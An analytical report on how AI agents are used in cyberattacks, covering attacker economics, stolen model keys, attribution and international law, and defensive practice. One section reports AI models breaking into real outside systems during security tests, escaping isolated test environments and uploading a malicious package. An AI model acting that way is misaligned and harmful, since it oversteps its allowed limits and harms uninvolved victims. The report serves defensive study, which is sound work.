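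An earlier case fits the rule more closely. CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, describes a Russian-speaking criminal who used several commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in more than 55 countries. When the criminal met stronger security, they moved on to another target, according to Carrier Management (2026). With hundreds of other devices to try, they lost almost nothing by giving up on one. Moderately good security may therefore be enough against such an attacker, even if it would not stop one who had chosen that organisation in particular.

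### Stolen model access

Agents need paid access to a model, and attackers have found ways to make other people pay. From 3 October to 5 November 2026, Amazon's network of decoy machines captured requests from ARTEX agents, including the agents' working records of their campaigns. Amazon concluded from these records that several groups with links to China were stealing credentials for AI models on a large scale and using the stolen keys for the computing needed to find more, as Greig reports. Another campaign used live deepfakes to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges.

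In the invented example, free computing halves the attacker's break-even gain, from $10,000 to $5,000. If each target takes only six minutes of the operator's time ($10) and $100 of computing, stolen access lowers the break-even gain from $5,500 to $500. A stolen key is worth more to the attacker when an attack needs less human work, because computing is then a larger share of the cost.

Amazon's evidence covers only agents that contacted its decoys, so it shows that such a self-financing operation exists but not how much of the credential theft the stolen keys paid for. Anthropic has described similar cases. GTG-50029, the lone French-speaking activist, worked for a month entirely on stolen keys. Affiliates of ShinyHunters used a key from one victim for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. In each case the keys came from Anthropic's customers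 rather than from Anthropic's own systems.

GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking criminal, took keys from an AI vendor and then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, reusing one method that worked with small changes for each target. The criminal's real aim was access to an unreleased Claude model, but more than a dozen approaches to getting it failed. Reusing a method across 30 companies was apparently much easier than getting into one well-protected system.

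A small company with no valuable data may still be worth attacking if it has a key for an AI model, which an attacker can steal and then use or sell. Agents lower the cost of attacking such a company, and demand for model access increases what the attacker can gain.

### What 832 banned accounts show about skill

A skilled operator can attack more victims when each attack costs less. Researchers disagree about whether lower costs also let unskilled people carry out attacks that used to require skill.

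The largest study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), covers 832 accounts that Anthropic, where the researchers work, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. For each account, the researchers summarised what the user had done, matched it to techniques in MITRE's catalogue and gave the user a risk score from 0 to 100. They calculated the score by adding, rather than multiplying, values for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. A user who develops working malware can therefore score highly even if nobody has found a victim.

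The share of users with at least a medium risk score rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The typical user applied the model to 16 techniques, a range that five years ago might have suggested a mature, well-funded group. Users' assessed skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (0.28), so differences in skill account for roughly 8% of the variation in the rest of the score.

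The study has several limits, some of which Guru and colleagues acknowledge. They included only accounts that Anthropic had caught and that they had enough detail about, and they could not see attackers who used other models. Better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. The score measures how worrying someone's use of the model was, not whether the attack succeeded.

Selection may also have weakened the correlation between skill and risk. Unskilled people who did nothing alarming would probably have escaped attention or left too little material to study, and leaving out these low-skill, low-risk cases makes skill and risk look less closely related than they are. A skilled attacker's ability may also be hard to judge when the model does much of the work, and errors in that judgement would weaken the correlation further.

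Most of these users still used AI to prepare attacks rather than to carry them out. About 69% used the model to develop tools such as malware, while only 54 of the 832 used it for lateral movement. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. In the second half of the year, more people with low or moderate skill used models during live operations. The study ended before ARTEX appeared, so it probably understates how common such use is now.

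### The dispute over skill

In September 2026 Anthropic went further, claiming in a heading that "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* summarises the claim as meaning that AI has removed the skill advantage state-sponsored hackers had over lone criminals. Anthropic's evidence is that an activist, several criminals and a state espionage operator each sustained campaigns against multiple victims. Anthropic thinks each campaign would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

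Anthropic says AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap", a narrower claim than CyberScoop's. A state could buy more labour and tools than an individual could, and an agent plainly replaces a lot of both. The people directing the agents may still have had some skill, and in some of Anthropic's cases they clearly did.

GTG-10007's agents produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Two of the group's operators were undergraduates studying computing and communications engineering. One of them had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive operations at another. AI may have given them the output of a larger team, but they already had technical training, so the case doesn't show what a beginner could do.

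The activist's case is better evidence for Anthropic's claim. Working alone, the activist used Claude to exploit a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program that runs many websites, and broke into at least four sites. In another attack, the activist's agents took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. But measuring how much skill the AI replaced would require knowing what the activist could do without it. Anthropic's 2026 cases are also not typical, so they may show the most that a small group can achieve.

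After Amazon investigated the FortiGate attacks, Moses judged that an individual or small group had reached a scale that would once have needed a much larger and more skilled team (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). But once inside a network, the attacker "largely failed" at anything beyond the most straightforward routes. In this case, AI increased the number of victims far more than it increased what the attacker could do to each one. However, the case became public in February 2026, and later models are much stronger.

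Others think the tools add no new capability. In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), Meyers, of CrowdStrike, said that AI had not produced new types of vulnerability. He said the tools do what people would do, but faster and against more targets, so defenders know how to respond. ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026) reports that the FBI likewise described attackers using AI to "run familiar techniques at machine speed".

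In the same interview, Meyers also said that capability had been outsourced and "now you only need the intent to be successful". The FBI warned that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise carry out complex operations. These statements are compatible because a technique can be 20 years old and familiar to every security team, yet too difficult for a particular criminal until software carries it out. The protection Herley described depended on few people being able and willing to do the work, so letting more people use old techniques is enough to weaken it.

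The claim that nothing is new also needs some qualification, because agents have helped to find flaws that nobody had documented, as in the activist's case. These flaws may belong to familiar types, and a defender who knows the type can prepare for it in general, but can't patch the specific flaw until a fix exists.

Intent is probably not enough, despite what Meyers says. The would-be cryptocurrency thieves in the exposed consoles that Check Point described had intent and the ARTEX framework, but they earned nothing. Storm-0940 also used ARTEX and gained lasting access at many organisations. The comparison is rough because the two groups wanted different things from different victims, but it suggests that the people choosing the targets and judging the results still affect the outcome.

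## Working out who is responsible for an attack

In the attacks on South Korean banks, CrowdStrike named the tool before the police knew whether one person or several had used it. Agents will probably make this more common, because many unrelated people can run the same software and leave nearly the same traces.

Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan argued in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015) that attribution is not a puzzle that investigators either solve or fail to solve. They described it as a way of reducing uncertainty on several levels, from the technical details of an intrusion to the political question of who ordered it and why. Adapting their approach to agents gives four questions:

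- Which tool carried out the attack?
- Which operator directed the tool?
- Which group, if any, does the operator work with?
- Which sponsor, such as a government, ordered or paid for the attack?

A security team trying to stop an intrusion mostly needs to know about the tool. The police need to identify an operator they can arrest, and a government considering sanctions needs to know who sponsored the attack.

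In a conventional attribution, investigators often identify the group behind an attack first, then use its known links to identify the sponsor. In late 2025 Moses linked a campaign against Western energy companies and other critical infrastructure to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, with high confidence. The attackers' infrastructure overlapped with that of a known group, Sandworm, and their choice of targets was consistent over several years. This evidence ties the campaign to Sandworm. Earlier investigations, such as the one behind the American indictment of six GRU officers in 2020, had already tied Sandworm to the GRU.

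### What the usual clues are worth

A distinctive habit can be very good evidence of who carried out an attack. In 2023 SecurityWeek reported that Amazon's decoy machines had caught malicious code with a unique signature. The signature let investigators connect apparently unrelated activity to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group.

When an agent carries out an attack, many of the habits it shows come from the model and the framework, so they point to the tool more than to the operator. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), whose title uses the US government's new term for AI, lists fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests and the use of newly discovered credentials as signs of an agent. Boero's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) reports that the agent on Amazon's decoy server worked for 12.7 minutes without a typing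 mistake. 林's *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令* (2026) reports that it also tried five ways of moving test data and switched as soon as one failed. An ordinary script makes no typing mistakes either, so the switching is the better sign of an agent, though neither sign helps much in identifying the operator.

The code in the FortiGate attacks also revealed something about the operator's skill but little about their identity. The programs failed in unusual situations, which Amazon considered typical of AI-generated code that nobody had refined, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Amazon took the attacker's struggle to write new exploits or fix failed attempts as further evidence of a novice. Code may come to reveal less about skill because stronger agents can do more of the fixing themselves, as GTG-20006's agents did when a security product flagged their malware. Lockheed Martin's team found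 the same program twice in 2009, but defenders can't count on that if an agent rewrites the program for each victim.

Investigators have long looked for spelling mistakes and odd phrases in ransom notes and phishing emails as clues to the writer's native language. Language models write fluently in many languages, so these texts are now weak evidence. The operator's own notes are better evidence. Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat research arm, recovered files in which an operator's instructions to an AI system were in English and the working notes were in French. One file recorded that the user spoke French through voice input. Talos concluded with medium confidence that the operator was a French speaker. However, hundreds of millions of people speak French, and a careful attacker could write notes in a second language.

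An attacker's working hours can suggest a time zone. GTG-1002's operators kept office hours, which Anthropic could see in its usage logs, but the victim of an agent that runs all night may see no such pattern. If the agent has to wait for approval before certain steps, such as first using stolen credentials on another machine, those steps should still fall mostly within the operator's working day. An investigator might therefore learn more from the timing of those steps than from all the activity together. Even a clear pattern doesn't identify a country, because nine to six in Beijing is also nine to six in Singapore and Perth, and ten to seven in Tokyo.

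Infrastructure, which was central to the Sandworm finding, can also mislead investigators. The FBI published about a hundred internet addresses from recent attacks but warned that each needed corroboration because it might since have passed to a harmless service. *Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes a campaign in which almost every request came from a different address, with more than 220 used against a single target. McCarthy and Ramati, who work for the cloud-security company Wiz, conclude that sharing and blocking addresses does very little against such attacks.

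They still connected this campaign to more than a dozen organisations, at varying levels of confidence. The signals included overlapping pools of addresses, an unusual build of a software library and the framework's task numbers, which kept rising from one victim to the next. To use invented numbers, if one company's logs contain tasks 4,000 to 4,100 and another's contain 4,101 to 4,250, the same installation probably attacked both. This clue connects the victims to each other but doesn't identify the attacker, and it would disappear if the operator changed how the software labels its tasks.

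The extortion case of 2025 and the FortiGate attacks suggest that the number of victims, once a rough guide to the size of the attacking group, is now a poor one. Amazon judged that the FortiGate attacker was not associated with a state-sponsored group, according to The Hacker News. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) says that individuals can deploy offensive automation with minimal infrastructure. An analyst who sees 50 simultaneous intrusions should therefore no longer assume that a large team is responsible.

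The choice of target probably loses less of its value as evidence than the other clues, because people still mostly choose the targets themselves. Investigators can infer what somebody wanted from a list of ministries and drone manufacturers, regardless of how the intruder got in. The evidence is much weaker when the operator names only a type of business and the agent picks the companies.

### How a shared tool changes the odds

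A clue is useful to the extent that it is more common in one suspect's attacks than in everyone else's. Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact. If G means that a particular group carried out the attack and H means that the attack shows a certain habit, then

P(G | H) = P(H | G) × P(G) / [P(H | G) × P(G) + P(H | not G) × P(not G)]

where P(G | H) is the probability that the group was responsible, given the habit.

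Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that the group carried out an attack, before checking for the habit. The habit appears in 80% of the group's attacks and 5% of other people's. Out of 100 such attacks, it would appear in 16 of the group's 20 and four of the other 80. The group therefore carried out 16 of the 20 attacks that show the habit, so finding it raises the probability to 80%.

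Now suppose the habit comes from a framework that anyone can download, and 40% of other people's attacks show it too. The analyst sees the same evidence at the victim, but it is much less useful for identifying the attacker.

| Invented case | Group's attacks that show the habit | Other attacks that show the habit | Probability that the group was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The habit is rare elsewhere | 16 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 80% |
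| A shared tool spreads the habit | 16 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 33% |
| The habit is equally common in everyone's attacks | 8 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 20% |

In the last case, the group has also started to vary its methods, and the habit appears in only 40% of its attacks. The analyst's estimate stays at 20%.

The ratio of the two rates measures the strength of the clue. It is 16 when the habit is rare elsewhere (80% divided by 5%) and only 2 once the tool has spread. Four independent clues with a ratio of 2 would together be as strong as a single clue with a ratio of 16, because 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. But clues from the same framework are not independent. An analyst who finds its file names, task numbering and usual order of steps may have learned only that somebody ran the framework.

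The calculation also assumes that the analyst knows how common a habit is among other attackers. When a new framework spreads within weeks, last year's 5% may be far too low, and an analyst who keeps using it will be too confident about who is responsible. Deliberate imitation causes the same kind of error. The FBI warns that attackers can change or fake the labels on their agents' traffic, so one group could make its work resemble another's.

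### Logs, consoles and the agents' own records

Attacks that use agents also create evidence that earlier intrusions did not, because the operator has to tell the agent in words what to do, and someone may be able to read those instructions later. A person working by hand usually leaves no written account of what they were trying to do.

A provider that runs the model can see the operator's instructions, the agent's actions and when each occurred. It also has account details, which may include a payment method or the IP addresses a customer connected from. If several accounts send closely related instructions, the provider can link their operators even when the victims have nothing visible in common.

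If attackers use stolen model keys, the name, address and payment records on the account belong to another victim, so they don't help identify the attackers. The instructions given to the model are still useful evidence because they came from the attackers.

If attackers run an open-weight model themselves, investigators get no evidence from a model provider. No company can notice the abuse, ban an account or answer a court order with logs of what the model did. If the attackers use an open-weight model hosted by another company, that company may have logs, but it may keep them only briefly or be in a country that does not cooperate with the investigators.

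Some records remain on the attacker's side whichever model the attacker uses. Talos says that AI coding programs often leave a log of the user's instructions on the computer that runs them, and it has collected many such logs from malicious users. Exposed consoles can be more useful because they contain the agents' reports as well as the operator's instructions. McCarthy and Ramati used an operator's leaked logs to study one attack from both sides. With both sets of logs, investigators can confirm from the victim's that an action took place and learn from the operator's why it was taken.

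Any of these records may be false. In one set of logs that Talos examined, a bulk-mail operator said that the people on a mailing list had once signed up to the service, but some of the lists plainly came from other companies. Agents' reports can also be wrong. In the cryptocurrency campaign, agents recorded thefts that had not happened, and investigators who relied on those reports would have wrongly blamed the operator for them.

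Amazon's decoys captured an unusual new kind of evidence, the agents' working records. Amazon made some of its decoys look like a widely used model service. TechnoEdge's *AI攻撃エージェントの「作業メモ」をAmazonのハニーポットが捕捉* (2026) reports that ARTEX agents sent requests to these decoys as if they were the real service, and that the requests contained the agents' instructions, a history of the tools they had used and the progress of their campaigns. Requests include such records because a language model generally keeps nothing from one request to the next, so an agent's software has to send the earlier conversation again each time.

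These records contained information that a list of addresses would not. For example, they showed that a verification company's server had rejected every recorded attempt to pass its identity checks with deepfakes. An investigator who found only the deepfake software might have assumed that it worked.

The records were less conclusive about who the operators were. Amazon had only moderate confidence in the link to China, based partly on instructions in simplified Chinese and on Chinese time-zone settings. Some of the text an agent sends may come from its framework, written in the language of the framework's developer or whoever modified that copy. An operator can also copy a time-zone setting along with the rest of someone else's configuration. Instructions that clearly came from an operator, such as a correction typed halfway through a campaign, would be better evidence than text that every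 installation sends.

This source of evidence may not last either. Operators now know that Amazon has read their agents' records, and the more careful ones will presumably check which services their agents contact.

### What a provider's attribution can establish

The strongest evidence in the GTG-1002 case concerns which AI model the attackers used, since it was Anthropic's own product. Anthropic traced the operators through accounts and usage logs, and banned accounts as it found them over about ten days. The handovers between operators, and apparently between teams, suggest an organised group. Anthropic also reports that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source testing tools, so a victim looking only at the tools would have had little to distinguish these attackers from others.

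There is much less public evidence about the sponsor. Anthropic calls GTG-1002 a Chinese state-sponsored group, and says so "with high confidence" in its shorter summary, but neither document explains what the link to the state was. Keeping office hours and choosing government agencies among other targets would fit employees of an intelligence service, but also a private contractor who steals information and then looks for a buyer.

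Anthropic may have better evidence that it can't publish, either because doing so would reveal how it finds attackers or because the evidence came from a government. Intelligence agencies and security companies often withhold evidence for the same reasons. But Moses at least named the kinds of evidence behind the Sandworm finding, and other companies had tracked Sandworm for years. Outsiders had no comparable record for GTG-1002. They can reasonably accept that somebody used Claude this way and still be unsure who employed the attackers.

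It would help if providers gave a separate level of confidence for each of the four questions. When a single sentence attributes an attack to a state-sponsored group with "high confidence", that could apply to the activity recorded in the logs, the group behind it or the state's sponsorship. The logs are much better evidence of the activity and the group than of the sponsorship.

### ARTEX and the origin of a tool

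A tool's country of origin was a poor clue to its user even before AI agents. Cobalt Strike, a commercial security-testing tool from an American company, has long been popular with Russian criminals and Chinese state hackers.

Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have abused the ARTEX software: Storm-0940, Storm-3358, Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet, Crystal Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. In Microsoft's names, "Typhoon" stands for China and "Sleet" for North Korea, while "Storm" with a number is a temporary name for a group Microsoft is still working to identify. Hackers linked to at least two governments have therefore used the same software, as have criminals.

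Even if investigators knew the nationality of ARTEX's developer, they could infer very little from it about who had used the software against a particular bank. McCarthy and Ramati warn against treating "ARTEX" activity as a single campaign, because it comes from multiple unrelated operators. The framework also has hundreds of modified copies, and not all carry its name.

A tool's origin might be slightly more useful just after its release, when most people who know about it share a language or a forum with its developer. An unusual modification could also be good evidence, because few people would have that copy. Both clues become weaker as more people download the tool or the modified copy.

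### Intrusions with no hostile operator

In 2026 investigators also had to consider the possibility that nobody had meant to attack the victim. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that the tests were simulated, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where other people could have installed it.

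Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, which do not include a case that British government testers reported.

Other developers had similar accidents. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) describes a case that Meta confirmed, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies. Talos describes an incident disclosed by OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During an approved test with deliberately relaxed safeguards, OpenAI's models escaped the isolated test environment, found and combined real vulnerabilities, and compromised systems in everyday use.

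To the victim, such an intrusion can look exactly like a crime. The logs show somebody searching for weaknesses, using credentials and moving between machines. No ransom note follows, which is also true of espionage, so the victim might reasonably suspect a foreign intelligence service. If the victim were a government department, that suspicion could have diplomatic consequences before anyone discovered the mistake.

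The four questions have unusual answers here: the tool is a model, the operators are people running a test, and their group and sponsor are a well-known company. The testers set a task without choosing the real victim, so investigators can't infer the attacker's motives from the target as they usually would. The developer can quickly establish who was responsible from its own logs, but the victim first has to know which developer to ask, or the developer has to notice the attack and get in touch.

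These accidents are rare compared with intrusions by criminals and states, so an investigator should start with a low probability that any given case is one. Signs that the intruder regarded the work as a test should raise that probability only a little. The FBI has seen attackers mark their traffic with reassuring words such as "authorized", and penetration-testing frameworks often use the language of testing no matter who runs them.

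People can still be responsible for an accident. The developer decided to run the test, and somebody failed to isolate it properly. The victim may be able to claim damages without proving that anyone meant harm. The absence of a hostile operator matters more for questions that depend on intent, such as whether to treat an intrusion as espionage.

### When a state is responsible

International law also has rules for deciding whether a state is responsible for an attack. The usual starting point is a set of articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. Under Articles 4 and 7, a state is responsible for the acts of its own organs, such as an intelligence agency, even if they exceed their orders. Under Article 8, it is responsible for the acts of private people if they were acting on its instructions or under its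 "direction or control".

Courts have disagreed about how much control a state must have over a group to be responsible for its actions. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice asked whether the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the contra rebels committed abuses. It decided that financing, training and equipping the rebels, selecting their targets and planning their operations would not be enough. In the *Tadić* case (1999), the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups. The International Court of Justice rejected that test for state responsibility in 2007, in a case about the genocide in Bosnia.

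Under the stricter test, a government can give private hackers a lot of help and still may not be responsible for their attacks. It could give a group an agentic framework, pay for its computing and suggest suitable targets without necessarily controlling any particular attack. It would be responsible for an attack it had instructed the group to carry out, but an outside investigator would need evidence of the instruction. The looser test would not always help, because the tribunal meant it for groups with some organisation and hierarchy, and one contractor with a dozen agents hardly counts as such a group.

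Security companies use "state-sponsored" for attackers who may be government employees, contractors or criminals whom a government merely tolerates. Calling an attack state-sponsored is therefore a weaker claim than saying that the state is legally responsible for it. Even if Anthropic's attribution of GTG-1002 is entirely correct, it does not establish which of these three groups the operators belonged to.

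Agents add a further problem because they make choices that nobody instructed them to make. Suppose a government directs a contractor to steal documents from a foreign defence ministry, and the contractor gives an agent this goal and leaves it to run unsupervised. The agent gets in through one of the ministry's suppliers and finds credentials for a hospital that uses the same supplier. It then breaks into the hospital as well, although neither the government nor the contractor chose the hospital as a target.

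One view is that the agent is equipment, however complicated. The contractor acted by releasing it with a broad goal, and the state that directed the contractor is responsible for what followed, much as it would be for a worm that spread further than planned. The case would be fairly easy if the operator were an intelligence officer, because a state is still responsible when its own officer's software exceeds the plan.

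The contrary argument is that an agent differs legally from a worm because it makes many of the important decisions after its release. A person who lays a mine or releases a worm has already built those decisions into it, whereas an agent makes many of them later, as it picks vulnerabilities, writes exploits and responds to defences. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) develops this argument for a different rule, under which civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. The Red Cross's guidance on that rule requires the civilian's act to cause the harm in one step, or to be an integral part of a concrete and coordinated operation.

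Saito and colleagues imagine an activist who tells a system of agents to break into a Russian military logistics company and then walks away. They conclude that this would count as indirect participation under the guidance, like making weapons, even though the activist deliberately directed the agents at a military target. They think this result conflicts with the rule's purpose.

They also propose a scale of how much the person specifies in advance. At Level 1 the person specifies the target, the method and every step, and at Level 5 only an objective. They argue that the law is adequate for the lower levels but not for Level 5. They place the activist at Level 5, but the activist named the company to attack, which seems to fit Level 4, where the person sets the scope and the system picks targets within it. They consider Level 4 cases contested but still manageable. The hardest cases may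 therefore be rarer than their example suggests, though in some exposed consoles the operators named only a type of business.

The argument is also weaker for state responsibility. Article 8 is about the conduct of people, and sending an agent after a target is a person's conduct. A court therefore has to decide whether the state controlled that person and whether what the agent did was part of the person's operation. It does not have to decide whether the state controlled the agent as if it were another member of the group.

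For the second part, the International Law Commission's commentary on Article 8 suggests asking whether people who exceeded a state's instructions did something incidental to the mission or clearly beyond it. Breaking into the supplier looks incidental, because it was a way to reach the ministry. The hospital break-in is harder to classify. The victim's lawyer could argue that a broad goal with no limits made it foreseeable, and the government's lawyer could answer that it did nothing to get the documents. The commentary was written for people, and no international court has yet applied it to an AI agent's choices.

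A state is responsible for an act attributed to it only if the act also breaks an international obligation. Some obligations may depend on what the state intended, and governments disagree about when an intrusion that only copies data breaks international law. If a state laboratory lost control of a test and its model entered a foreign company's systems, the intrusion would probably be attributable to the state, but the lack of intent could affect whether it was unlawful.

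In the hospital case, a court's decision could depend on whether the operator's instructions excluded other organisations, whether anybody approved the move into the hospital, and whether the operator stopped the agent after finding out. Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible for conduct that it later acknowledges and adopts as its own. Saito and colleagues suggest that companies hosting agents should record how much each user specified at the start. They concede that this would not cover people who run agents on their own hardware, where no platform keeps a log. In those cases, investigators would have to seize the machine or find that its owner had left the console open.

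## Which assumptions of cyber defence fail and which hold

An organisation can defend itself without knowing who sent an agent against it, but it needs to know which of its security practices still make sense. Many date from a time when skilled attackers were scarce, worked at human speed and ignored unimportant systems.

The most useful evidence comes from *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a blog post of 24 November by David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, and two colleagues. Martin (2026) reports its main findings in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents involving agentic offensive frameworks. None of the exploited weaknesses were new, and the tools the agents ran gave attackers no new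 capabilities. Compared with people, though, the agents worked faster, searched exhaustively, learned immediately from failures and cost little. They also produced a lot of activity that defenders could see. The NCSC concluded that good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reached much the same conclusion a week later: the frameworks change neither attackers' techniques nor the flaws they target, but increase the number of victims and the variety of routes that attackers try. CISA refers readers to the NCSC's post, so their assessments are not entirely independent, but CISA had also responded to incidents itself. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, reports that CISA declined to say how many federal agencies attackers had breached this way.

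The table gives a verdict on six assumptions that security teams commonly work by, on the evidence up to early December 2026.

| Working assumption | Verdict |
|---|---|
| There is time to patch after disclosure | Fails for systems that face the internet |
| Forgotten or minor systems go unnoticed | Fails once an operator has chosen the organisation |
| An alert can wait for an analyst | Fails for signs that an intruder is gaining access |
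| Known signatures and blocked addresses keep their value | Signatures lose some of it, addresses most of it |
| Noisy activity means an unskilled attacker | Fails |
| A failed attempt ends the matter | Fails, though some attackers still give up |

### Time to patch

Organisations have understandable reasons to delay a patch. It can break other software, so somebody has to test it, and in many large organisations a committee has to approve each change to an important system, while an attacker with an agent needs no such approval. *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (Ellis, 2026) gives the example of an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because other software on it depends on something from before 2007.

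Delays in patching were tolerable as long as attackers needed time too. Now attacks often start within two days of an exploit's publication. Suppose that attacks on a new flaw always begin two days after its disclosure, and that a patch is available from the start. An organisation that installs patches every 30 days will be exposed to 93% of such flaws, with an average exposure of 13 days across all flaws. With weekly patching, it will still be exposed to 71% of them, but the average falls to 1.8 days. Weekly patching is therefore well worth doing, although most attacks now begin before the patch is installed. Daily patching would remove the exposure in this example, but it can't help with a zero-day.

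Defenders also have more patches to install. The Record quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, who expects a "patch wave" as AI tools uncover many hidden flaws in quick succession. The NCSC advises automatic updates where possible. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* also reports the agency's warning that some old systems no longer receive updates, so their owners have to replace them or bring them back into support. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that by 1 December the agency wanted organisations to patch within hours.

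Faster patching would have stopped only some of the attacks the NCSC described. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) lists the weaknesses involved: credentials that employees had accidentally left in code repositories, default passwords, missing authentication, misconfigured infrastructure, and flaws in the interfaces programs use to exchange data. The NCSC wrote that most weaknesses "can still be patched", but a vendor cannot patch a password that an employee has published, so the organisation has to find and revoke it.

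The assumption holds slightly better for systems inside a network, because an attacker has to get into the network first. The NCSC predicted roughly this pattern in an earlier assessment. It judged that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities, and that systems without the latest fixes would face more attacks.

### Forgotten and minor systems

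*ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) summarises an argument by Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, that agents change which organisations attackers study closely. Like Herley, Roth starts from the scarcity of skilled attackers, which left most organisations facing only automated scanning for the same few weaknesses. He argues that agents make it practical to study an ordinary organisation's custom applications, old interfaces and forgotten web addresses. The NCSC similarly said that attackers might once have missed a forgotten key for years but can now find it in minutes.

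An AI agent can attack an organisation with little direction from its operator. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, which CrowdStrike analyst Eric Loui described at a conference in November. The operator named the target and asked for a way in, without telling the agent which services to examine or how to look. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw. This is only one case, and Loui presumably chose it because it was striking.

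Exhaustive searching matters because an organisation usually has many minor systems. Suppose it has 200, and each has a 1% chance of containing an easy way in. A person with time to test ten will find an opening about 10% of the time, while an agent that tests all 200 will find at least one 87% of the time. The organisation can no longer rely on the attacker missing its weak systems, even though each system is as secure as before.

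Many teams score each flaw separately and fix the most severe first, so minor ones can wait for years. But the FBI warned on 5 December that agents quickly combine several minor misconfigurations to gain administrative control. For example, a disused test server may contain nothing valuable except a password that still works on the payroll system. Neither problem looks urgent on its own. The FBI therefore recommends fixing whatever lies on a path to critical systems or sensitive data, instead of ranking flaws by severity alone.

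An obscure organisation may still escape attack because no operator has thought of it. But once someone has named an organisation as a target, obscurity does very little to protect its neglected systems.

### Alerts that wait for an analyst

The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) warns that an agent may set off many alerts and still finish its attack before defenders can coordinate a response. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) warns that people may find it impossible to identify, assess and react to an attack in time.

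Defenders lose time waiting for approval to act, as well as waiting for an analyst to look at the alert. According to Roth, an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a production system offline "can still take an hour". An analyst who suspects an intruder on an online shop's main server has to find somebody with the authority to close the shop. That person will want to know how certain the analyst is, because a false alarm would cost sales. Better detection software does not speed up this approval.

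CISA recommends that organisations establish in advance who owns each system, and authorise particular people to take containment steps that the organisation has already approved and tested. Some organisations also let software take those steps automatically, which has drawbacks.

Some alerts, such as a scan of the public website, can usually wait until morning, but a new administrator account that nobody remembers creating needs a response that night. A late response is still useful, particularly against spies who plan to stay for months. An analyst responding late will need intact logs, so CISA advises organisations to copy logs to a separate platform and protect them from tampering.

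### Known signatures and blocked addresses

Security software recognises known malware by its signature, a pattern such as a particular stretch of code. Signatures and lists of blocked addresses work because attackers reuse tools and addresses, as the intruder who targeted Lockheed Martin did in 2009. Attackers reused tools largely to save work, and agents have greatly reduced the work of making new ones.

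Threat analysts told Johnson that attackers increasingly build new malware for each victim. This makes it harder to recognise attackers by their tools, or to group malware into "families" as security companies traditionally have. Saxton (2026) writes in *Three hours from a stolen token to full admin* that a new detection rule in government still takes weeks to go live, while agents such as GTG-20006's can rebuild a program as soon as a security product flags it. By the time the rule is running, attackers may have stopped using the program it was written to detect.

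Signatures still catch some attackers. The NCSC found that agents mostly run common, off-the-shelf security tools, many of which defenders can already detect. An attacker who downloads a framework and doesn't modify it should remain fairly easy to recognise.

Addresses lose their value faster because attackers can easily change them. The FBI's December list of addresses will probably be more useful for searching old logs than for blocking new traffic.

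Behaviour is a better sign to watch for, because an agent can rewrite its malware for every victim but will struggle to get far without using the credentials it steals. The FBI lists fast decisions, quickly changed requests and the use of newly found credentials as signs of an agent. These can reveal an intrusion in progress, though they don't identify the operator. ARTEX attacks may also begin with a burst of traffic or create accounts within seconds. CISA adds that defenders should look for disabled security tools and for outgoing traffic that is unusual for the system sending it.

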